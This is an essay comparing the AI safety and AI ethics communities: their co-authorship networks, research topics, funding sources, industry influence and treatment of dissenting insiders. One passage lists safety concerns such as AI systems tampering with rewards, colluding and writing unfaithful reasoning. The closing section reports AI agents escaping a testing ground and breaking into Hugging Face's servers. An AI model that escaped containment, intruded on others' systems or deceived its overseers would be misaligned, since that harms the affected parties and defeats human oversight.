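The study by Ahmed and her colleagues appeared in that special issue. They began it in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met people with these interests, and she wanted to know what would happen when a small, close group suddenly had a lot of money. The team looked at who had received the fund's grants, then examined online community-building (including career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how people in these settings behaved and read what they wrote.

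Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share moral values and a way of producing knowledge. In "AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed", an episode of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said that many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to have read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's works and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They also built quickly on one another's forum posts, which were not peer reviewed. Because members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people who have never visited the forums.

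People involved with effective altruism did not always share its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that people wearing effective altruist merchandise would say to her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Some computer science professors took FTX money to get out of teaching for a semester and never asked what the donor wanted to achieve.

Ahmed has worked at AI Now and suggested on the podcast that AI safety had spread through hype, so she is not a neutral observer. But people much closer to AI safety have described it similarly. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, warned that the field is so concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area that groupthink can be mistaken for truth. Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was far easier to take someone he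 already knew than "a random person from the internet".

There is good reason to believe that AI safety is close-knit. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their study, so it can't show whether AI safety is more close-knit than AI ethics. Many young academic fields are also close-knit, with people who read the same books and give one another jobs.

### Who belongs to each community?

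Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, ran one of the movement's regular surveys in 2020. About 71 percent of respondents were men, 76 percent were white and 82 percent were 34 or younger. Respondents were volunteers from the whole movement, so the figures are only a rough guide to its safety-focused members.

There is no good equivalent survey of the AI ethics community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that scholars have started to map the AI safety community but not the AI ethics community. The closest is a survey of 93 researchers from both fields by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*. Of these researchers, 47 percent lived in North America and 44 percent in Europe. About 71 percent worked in academia, 68 percent had a doctorate or were completing one, and on average they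 had spent a little over four years in the field. The two surveys covered different populations and used different methods, so their results cannot establish which community is more diverse. The second survey does suggest that people in Africa, Asia and Latin America play little part in either community.

Bo and colleagues grouped their 93 researchers by type of research instead of by camp: 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on moral questions. The technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the others and placed less value on studies with human participants. Most of the sample came from the mailing list of a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers who avoid such meetings may be even less inclined to collaborate.

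### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller made the most detailed measurement of the gap, using co-authorship. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including the big machine-learning and language conferences as well as FAccT and AIES. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". Many of the matching papers had nothing to do with either subject, so they used a language model to filter those out based on titles and abstracts, which left 6,442 papers.

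Next they classed papers containing only safety terms as pure safety, those containing only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

The study measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-author links that join two people on the same side. Across the whole network, that share was 83.1 percent. Among links that involved a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2 percent.

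The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the two sides counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for both sides. Out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross over. Safety authors therefore have 47 of their 64 links within their own side, and ethics authors have 36 of their 53. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, about half of the links would still have stayed within one side by chance, so 83 percent is high, but not as high as it sounds.

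A bigger difficulty is that 51 percent of the 4,564 repeat authors were mixed, neither purely safety nor purely ethics, and the three homophily figures have no obvious place for them. The figures are consistent with one another to the first decimal place if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated the mixed authors.

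Roytburg and Miller cannot have left out the mixed authors. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can never have shared a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, so without the mixed authors there would be no cross-links and homophily would be 100 percent. Most likely, they assigned each mixed author to the side on which that person had published more. Someone with six safety papers and four ethics papers would then count as a safety author, and a paper they wrote with another safety author would count as a collaboration within safety.

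The headline figure is better read as showing that researchers mostly write with people who share their main focus, though many have also done some work on the other subject. Roytburg and Miller describe it as showing that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which cannot be right if half the authors have done some work on both.

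The method also produces some homophily by itself. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, which makes them more likely to get the same label. To test their result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among the authors at random and found much less homophily. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a person's label and the papers that produced it, so the test cannot show how much of the measured homophily comes from the method.

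### What a keyword can and cannot show

Anyone can repeat a keyword sort on thousands of papers without asking the authors which camp they belong to. It works best for terms that only one side uses. Few people write about "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to accept correction, unless they have read the alignment literature.

Other terms are much less reliable. Roytburg and Miller put "explainability", "testing" and "validation" on the safety list, although people who audit hiring software use these words all the time. "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so a paper could count as mixed because of a single phrase. This probably explains part of the 51 percent, since an author with many papers has many chances to use a word from the other list. It also means that some apparent bridges between the fields reflect only the words that papers happen to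 use.

Keywords also cannot identify members of a community. A computer scientist who filters hate speech from a website may never have been to FAccT, and a specialist in distributional shift may know nothing about effective altruism. Both would appear in the network, the first under ethics and the second under safety. The study therefore measures the distance between two sets of research topics, and an unknown share of the safety researchers are effective altruists.

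The size of the gap also depends on how a study defines "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a very broad definition that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, an audit for racial bias would be safety research, and much of the measured gap would be a division within one field.

### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also report that very few people connect the two sides. If Ana has written one paper with a safety researcher and another with an ethics researcher, she sits on a chain that joins them. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors sit on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the sides. The abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results give that figure for authors.

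Losing these two hundred or so researchers would damage contact between safety and ethics, but it would do nearly as much damage to contact between any two groups in the network. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains. The concentration comes almost entirely from a few prolific researchers having a huge number of co-authors.

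The lengths of the chains are more revealing. The table gives the percentage of author pairs who are connected through co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

The two groups are somewhat separate, since 16.9 percent of the mixed pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. Surprisingly, the middle column shows that an ethics author can reach a larger share of the safety authors within five steps than of the other ethics authors. The safety side looks like a fairly dense cluster, which fits what Ahmed and colleagues and Transformer describe. The ethics side looks more like many small groups with few links between them, perhaps because its members come from so many disciplines.

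Conferences also separate the fields, mostly because few safety papers appear at ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro found 97.1 percent of safety papers at machine-learning and language conferences and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences they covered. Ethics researchers do present at the big conferences. More than half of the pure ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection must have appeared outside FAccT and AIES, even if every paper from those two conferences was pure ethics. The two groups therefore often present at the same conferences, but they don't write many papers together.

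### What do they write about?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked which dangers each field studies. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers that FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they started with an existing collection of 383 papers. They then added 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and organisations and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

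They then listed 60 specific risks that ethics papers discuss and 56 that safety papers discuss. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three risks. In a second pass, the same person could choose from both lists, so an ethics paper could receive a safety risk and vice versa.

Risks that appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers included the unequal effects of AI on the environment, software that manages people at work, the collection of personal data without consent, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. Ethics researchers also studied systems that are fair by some measure but that people do not experience as fair.

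The safety papers had their own subjects. Some dealt with AI systems that tamper with their reward signal, collude with each other or improve themselves repeatedly. Others covered "mesa-optimization", in which a system develops a goal during training that differs from the one its designers intended. Safety researchers also worried that the reasoning a language model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer.

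Seven kinds of risk turned up in both collections, usually with a difference in emphasis:

| Shared risk | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Can the person affected understand and use the explanation? | What is happening inside the model, and can we monitor it? |
| Badly specified systems | Do people and the system misunderstand each other in real use? | Do the designers understand what the system does or should do? |
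| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests capture fairness? | Do the tests capture robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Is the system reliable throughout its working life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did the data include stolen or abusive material? | How do the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Changes in the data after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system keep working? |
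| Malicious use | Can people misuse AI for impersonation or give it unethical commands? | Can attackers get round its safeguards or poison its data? |

An engineer could plausibly answer both questions with one set of benchmark tests. Governance would take more work, because even if a system is perfectly reliable, nobody may be liable for the harm it does.

The fields also differ in method. Ethics researchers often ask the people affected to take part in the research, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from the safety papers. Safety researchers inspect the written reasoning of language models to catch bad behaviour, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in ethics research. Silva and Oduro saw a similar contrast, counting 94 percent of safety papers that relied on automated metrics. They found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society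 directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

That last comparison partly reflects the study's definitions. Silva and Oduro had a language model put each paper into exactly one category, and they defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups. A safety paper that focused on such harms would therefore tend to count as ethics. This objection applies less to the figure for automated metrics, since either field could use them.

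### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two collections were growing more alike over time. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the lists year by year. Most of the change came from safety papers moving closer to the average ethics paper, with less movement in the other direction.

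One explanation is that safety researchers have become more interested in people. Now that millions of people use language models, a researcher who once studied hypothetical robots can study how a chatbot flatters or misleads its users, which is close to what ethics researchers were already doing. Researchers from several disciplines told Bo and colleagues in interviews that the field was shifting from hypothetical problems to how people and AI systems affect each other.

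Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest that the program may have detected similarities in style as well as subject, because many scientists now write with the help of AI, which makes their prose more alike. The mix of laboratories in the safety collection could also have changed from year to year. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

The comparison of risks has weaknesses too. One person labelled all 3,550 papers, working in random order and seeing only titles and abstracts. This reduces some kinds of bias, but there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have chosen differently. Abstracts can also mislead, since researchers may mention fairness or catastrophe there and never return to it in the paper.

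Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of papers probably affects how separate safety and ethics look. They left out blog posts, and so missed much of what safety researchers write on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their safety collection includes work from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its most common subjects are ordinary engineering problems such as poor modelling choices. Safety might have looked further from ethics if they had included the forums. But they also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is the work most likely to resemble AI ethics, so including it might have made the two look closer.

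### Do the two studies conflict?

Roytburg and Miller found a gap in who works with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found overlap in what researchers write about. Both findings can hold, because two researchers, one in a sociology department and the other at a safety organisation in Berkeley, can spend the same year on faulty benchmarks and never hear of each other. Roytburg and Miller write that the gap persists despite a large overlap in themes, and they attribute it more to social and institutional barriers than to intellectual ones.

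The studies also separate ethics from safety differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a paper as ethics if it appeared at FAccT or AIES, whatever its topic, while Roytburg and Miller classify papers by the words they contain. A FAccT paper on explainability is therefore an ethics paper in the first study but might be a safety or mixed paper in the second. If Roytburg and Miller had sorted authors by institution or conference instead, they might have found a wider or narrower gap.

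Neither study can show whether researchers, like their subjects, are starting to cross between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, so joint papers could have become more common since 2020 without their figures showing it. They have published their data, so someone could check fairly easily by splitting the network by year.

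## Who pays for each community, and does industry shape what it says?

A few people with technology fortunes pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments, while AI ethics researchers rely more on university salaries, public grants and long-established American foundations. Critics say both communities have come to depend on the industry they are supposed to scrutinise.

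### Safety money comes from a few fortunes

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Holden Karnofsky helped build under the name Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it changed its name in November 2025, partly to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then it was also spending other donors' money. It now runs separate funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare, and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join them.

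Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown fast. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, the head of its AI safety grants reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. It is hurrying because it thinks AI may transform society within a few years. It also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the money when it comes.

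Much of this money goes to a handful of groups. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. One $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. This speed helps if time is short, but the process leaves a few people with a great deal of influence over which ideas the field pursues.

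Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is another important donor. He gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in its main 2025 round. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

For a few months in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried looked likely to outspend them both. His FTX Future Fund opened in February and had committed about $160 million to AI safety and several other causes by September. In November his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees who had hired people based on promised funding never received the rest of the money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankrupt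 company.

### The Anthropic fortune

The next wave of money may come from an AI company. Dario Amodei, who was lead author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. By October the seven founders held about $99 billion in stock at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the pledge was worth $112 billion at that price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has given away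 a little over $4 billion for all causes since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki.

None of the $112 billion is certain. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and its value depends on the share price. The founders have not promised the money to AI safety or to effective altruism either. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that employees have also made pledges, which the company will match by up to three to one. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives.

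Charities for the global poor and for animals hope for a share of the money. Pollard quotes Peter Singer calling it "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to do something about extreme poverty. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now attacks the movement, expects effective altruism to benefit most. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says the flood of money should worry people.

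Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei was close to effective altruism in its early days but now keeps his distance, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The personal ties are still close. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

### Does AI get more than global health?

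Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. He said that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI".

The figures for 2024 support him. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the movement, directed about $397 million that year, nearly all of it to health and poverty programmes. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent over $1 billion on all causes, according to Longterm Wiki, so the $351 million for AI safety was about a third of its spending. Pirate Wires, which is hostile to the movement, put the 2025 giving of six grant-makers aligned with effective altruism at $1.25 billion.

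Robinson's claim is much less secure for 2026. If Coefficient Giving meets its forecast, it will commit as much to AI safety in one year as it gave to everything in 2025. It says it is also giving significantly more to global health, but doesn't say how much. Global health may still receive more than AI safety, but probably not "much more," as Robinson puts it. The AI figures also appear to leave out some policy work, so a full count would narrow the gap further.

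### Foundations, universities and public grants

AI ethics has no donor like Moskovitz. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Resolution's grant was 43 times as large.

In 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation, its members include Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and the Packard Foundation, and its grants will cover democracy, education, culture, work and security. The kind of AI ethics research presented at FAccT is only part of this. A grant might equally go to musicians who want to protect their songs or to colleges deciding what to do about chatbots.

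The coalition has a shared fund, but its members also count grants they make separately. In May 2026, the fund announced its first awards, worth $8 million, in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. It gave $500,000 each to AI Now, DAIR, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI, a forum that Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society, which will begin by asking people in public libraries how they want communities to use AI. The coalition set aside a further $10 million for an open competition. MacArthur separately announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the coalition.

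Governments pay for both kinds of research. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, and its research agency gave £31 million to a university programme, Responsible AI UK. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded both subjects with outside partners. In 2019 it and Amazon set up a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, with each paying half. It later set up a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Public funding can also be withdrawn. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the NSF began to cancel grants for work on diversity and misinformation, which are close to the concerns of many ethics researchers.

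Companies give money directly too. Facebook promised $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, and Data & Society began with a gift from Microsoft. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for alignment research in late 2023. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation has since given $40.5 million to 208 American community groups, an average of about $195,000, and promised another $50 million for 2026. Most of those groups do no research on AI, so their grants shouldn't be counted as funding for AI ethics.

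### How large is the gap?

The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the biggest pot on each side, expressed per year.

| Donor | Amount per year | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and training |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | More than $1 billion (forecast) | The same |
| Humanity AI, 2025–2030 | $100 million on average | AI in democracy, education, culture, work and security |

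By these figures, the safety side had about three and a half times as much money in 2025 and will have roughly ten times as much in 2026. The true ratio for research could be higher, because much of the Humanity AI money will go to other things and some of it may replace grants the ten foundations would have made anyway.

It could also be lower. Humanity AI pays nothing for a sociologist who studies hiring software on a university salary, and most of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed worked in academia. Safety researchers at independent organisations need donors to cover rent, salaries and often large computing bills. Nobody publishes a total for either community that includes salaries, public grants and the work companies do themselves. The largest missing item may well be in-house teams at AI companies, whose employers are in an obvious position to influence what they say.

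### Do effective altruists serve the AI companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. The usual argument about AI is that the cost of obeying a rule falls hardest on small companies. If every developer needed a licence costing $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million would lose half its revenue. A large company might therefore welcome the licence because it hurts competitors, and would be glad to have sincere people warn the public that unlicensed AI could kill everyone.

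Effective altruists helped create the companies that could benefit. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, with Moskovitz taking part, and Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million the next year. These funders hoped, like people who take jobs in AI labs, that careful people would be in charge when it mattered. A critic can point out that two more very large companies are now racing to build AGI.

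In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service to place more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows' offices were working on AI law. Critics told Politico that the network was steering politicians to focus on remote catastrophes and support licensing, which would help the leading companies. Horizon denied pushing fellows towards any particular policy.

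Congress has relied on outside fellows for decades because its members have small budgets and few technical staff. Horizon was not the only group supplying them. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another set of AI fellows, placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Open Philanthropy did not sell an AI product, though its main donor held shares in a company that did. The fellowships show that the network had access. Proving capture would require evidence that a fellow changed a rule and that the change favoured the companies, which is difficult to get from outside a congressional office.

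Gebru's version of the charge, from October 2026, concerns almost the opposite kind of rule, one that lets companies regulate themselves. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei market faulty products as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". In her view, this lets them avoid liability under existing laws. If a bank's software turned down black borrowers, a court could already apply discrimination law, but a company that persuades everyone to discuss a hypothetical superintelligence may never have to answer for the software it has sold.

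She had a good example from two days earlier, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of several AI companies, including Amodei, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. A company can abandon a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

But Anthropic has also asked for rules that it could not abandon. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it proposed letting the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and Amodei wanted regulation as rigorous as that of aviation. These proposals fit the licensing version of the charge better than Gebru's, but they also fit the innocent explanation that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, takes the licensing view and accuses groups linked to effective altruism of belonging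 to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

Gebru and Sacks could each be right about some companies at some times. But the safety movement's main effect can't be both to keep binding rules away and to bring them in. Supporters of either theory should say in advance which policies would count against it. Otherwise, they can explain a company's opposition to a rule as protecting its profits and its support as shutting out competitors, and nothing the company does could show that the theory is wrong.

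### What would count as independence?

Safety groups have supported rules that AI companies oppose, which is one reasonable test of whether industry shapes what they say. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received Open Philanthropy grants, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which weakens the claim that its purpose was to burden start-ups. As of 2026, the backers of political funds that oppose the safety camp include Meta and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who gave his own money.

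That is strong evidence that effective altruists don't simply speak for the AI industry. It is weaker evidence on whether they go easy on Anthropic, the company they are closest to. Anthropic did ask for major changes to SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm support, so the safety groups wanted more than Anthropic did in that case. Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, although a pause would presumably have hurt his investment in Anthropic. But both cases came before the share sale, when far less money was at stake.

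Some of the sharpest criticism of effective altruism comes from people who fear AI catastrophe themselves. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published three days before Pollard's report on the windfall, argued that the movement is entangled with the AI companies and too willing to let machines take over from people, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Gebru thinks the talk of extinction is overblown and useful to the companies, whereas Williams worries that effective altruists will fail to act on the risk.

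The magazine that published Williams also ran *Suicidal Compassion* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is concerned more with ideas than with shares. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to create it. If only the total amount of happiness matters, and machines could be much happier than people, then replacing people might look like progress. Hendrycks's argument applies only to someone who accepts both premises and would act on them, and many effective altruists accept neither. Still, someone with that view could behave dangerously without owning shares in an AI company.

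A donor's wealth could affect research groups even if nobody ever gives them an order. Suppose that 20 small groups apply for money from people who made their fortunes at Anthropic. Ten design tests that the company could use, and ten argue that it should stop training new models. The donors may honestly judge that the tests are more practical. After a few years, the ten testing groups have doubled in size, several of the others have closed, and young researchers have noticed which subject leads to a job. The field has moved towards work that the company can accept, even though everyone involved was sincere.

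Some effective altruists have made much the same point about their own movement. They add that people may hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work, or may judge OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for the same conduct. Employees reply that they have pledged much of their stock to charity and that owning it barely affects their decisions. But a pledge does not remove the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give away $10 million in shares still has a reason to want the price to rise. That reason may feel stronger when the money is meant to save children's lives.

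A donor could reduce the problem by selling the shares early or by giving control of the money to people with no connection to the company. Grants that last several years would also help, since a group that has to reapply every year takes a greater risk by annoying anyone. Coefficient Giving has made some long grants. It also encourages staff at AI companies to leave and start their own projects, which takes talent away from the companies but brings more people into the field who own company stock and have former colleagues still working there.

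### Has company money tamed AI ethics?

Safety-focused effective altruists can fairly ask whether AI ethics researchers are any more independent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known evidence on this question, and it compares technology companies with cigarette makers. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry paid for much medical research. It seldom needed anyone to lie, because it could look for scientists who were already studying other causes of cancer and help them do more of that work. The journals then filled with honest papers about something other than smoking.

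Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to know how many academics were in a position to be influenced in this way. They took the computer science departments of four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and searched professors' websites and CVs for links to large technology companies. They then worked out percentages for the AI professors whose funding they could trace:

| | All AI professors | Those who had published on AI ethics or fairness |
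|---|---|---|
| Company funding as an academic | 52% | 58% |
| Any company funding or job, including as a student | 84% | 97% |

The right-hand column covers only 33 people, so the difference between 52 and 58 percent is about two professors. That is too small to conclude that companies deliberately target ethicists. Ties to industry were normal at these four universities, among ethics researchers as much as among their colleagues.

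These figures don't show that the money changed anybody's conclusions. The bottom row counts a summer job at Google in 2005 the same as a large current grant. The percentages leave out professors who said nothing about their funding, and the four departments, all rich and two of them close to Silicon Valley, may be unlike departments elsewhere. To measure an effect, someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote about the same question. Lundh and colleagues made this kind of comparison for medicine in a 2017 review, and found that drug trials paid for by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked. The same thing could happen in AI ethics, but it may be harder to detect, because a paper about justice has no equivalent of a trial result.

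A related charge against the companies themselves is "ethics washing", or using talk about ethics to look responsible and put off binding rules. In March 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it nine days later after protests about one member. That spring, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase about the European Union's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons, and said that the group, in which industry was heavily represented, had softened these "red lines" into mere concerns.

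Researchers can be involved in ethics washing without doing anything dishonest. A company that pays for 50 papers on how to make face recognition fairer helps 50 people do useful work, but it also makes the public debate more likely to be about fairer face recognition than about whether the police should have it at all. Safety grants from Anthropic's shareholders would have the same selection effect.

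One reply from ethics researchers is that company employees produced a good deal of the work that embarrassed companies. Gebru, for example, worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published the error rates of Microsoft's face-analysis program. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gave another reply in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), warning that people who dismiss all ethics as public relations give up the reasoning they need to criticise the companies.

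Many ethics researchers accept the charge that industry money influences their field, and they want to change where the money comes from. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, after the company forced out the leaders of its ethics team. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), Gebru says that research needs to be "decoupled from corporations or the military". She admires Te Hiku Media, a small organisation in New Zealand that builds language tools on its own computers rather than on ones rented from Google or Amazon.

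Foundation money only partly frees researchers from dependence on the tech industry. The Omidyar fortune comes from eBay and the Packard fortune from Hewlett-Packard, while Mozilla earns most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser. These ties are looser than a founder's shares in Anthropic, since few of the donors' fortunes depend on the success of one AI company. But these donors also give smaller grants. A researcher who refuses company money may be unable to afford the computing needed to study the largest models.

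### What happens to insiders who object?

Employees who disagree with their company have to consider their salary, shares and access to its models. Platformer's 2024 article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern found in both communities. A company hires idealistic people to study the harm its products might do and supports them for a while. Later the executives lose interest, the team loses its budget, and some of its members complain in public. The company then breaks up the team and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility. Its examples included Google's AI ethics team after Gebru's dismissal and the safety staff at OpenAI.

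OpenAI's history suggests that a seat on the board may not be enough either. In November 2023 its directors, two of whom had links to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman as chief executive because they no longer trusted him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at risk, and he was back within five days. The following May, Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. When current and former employees called for better whistleblower protection that June, the company replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

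The latest dispute began with an accident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

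OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them.

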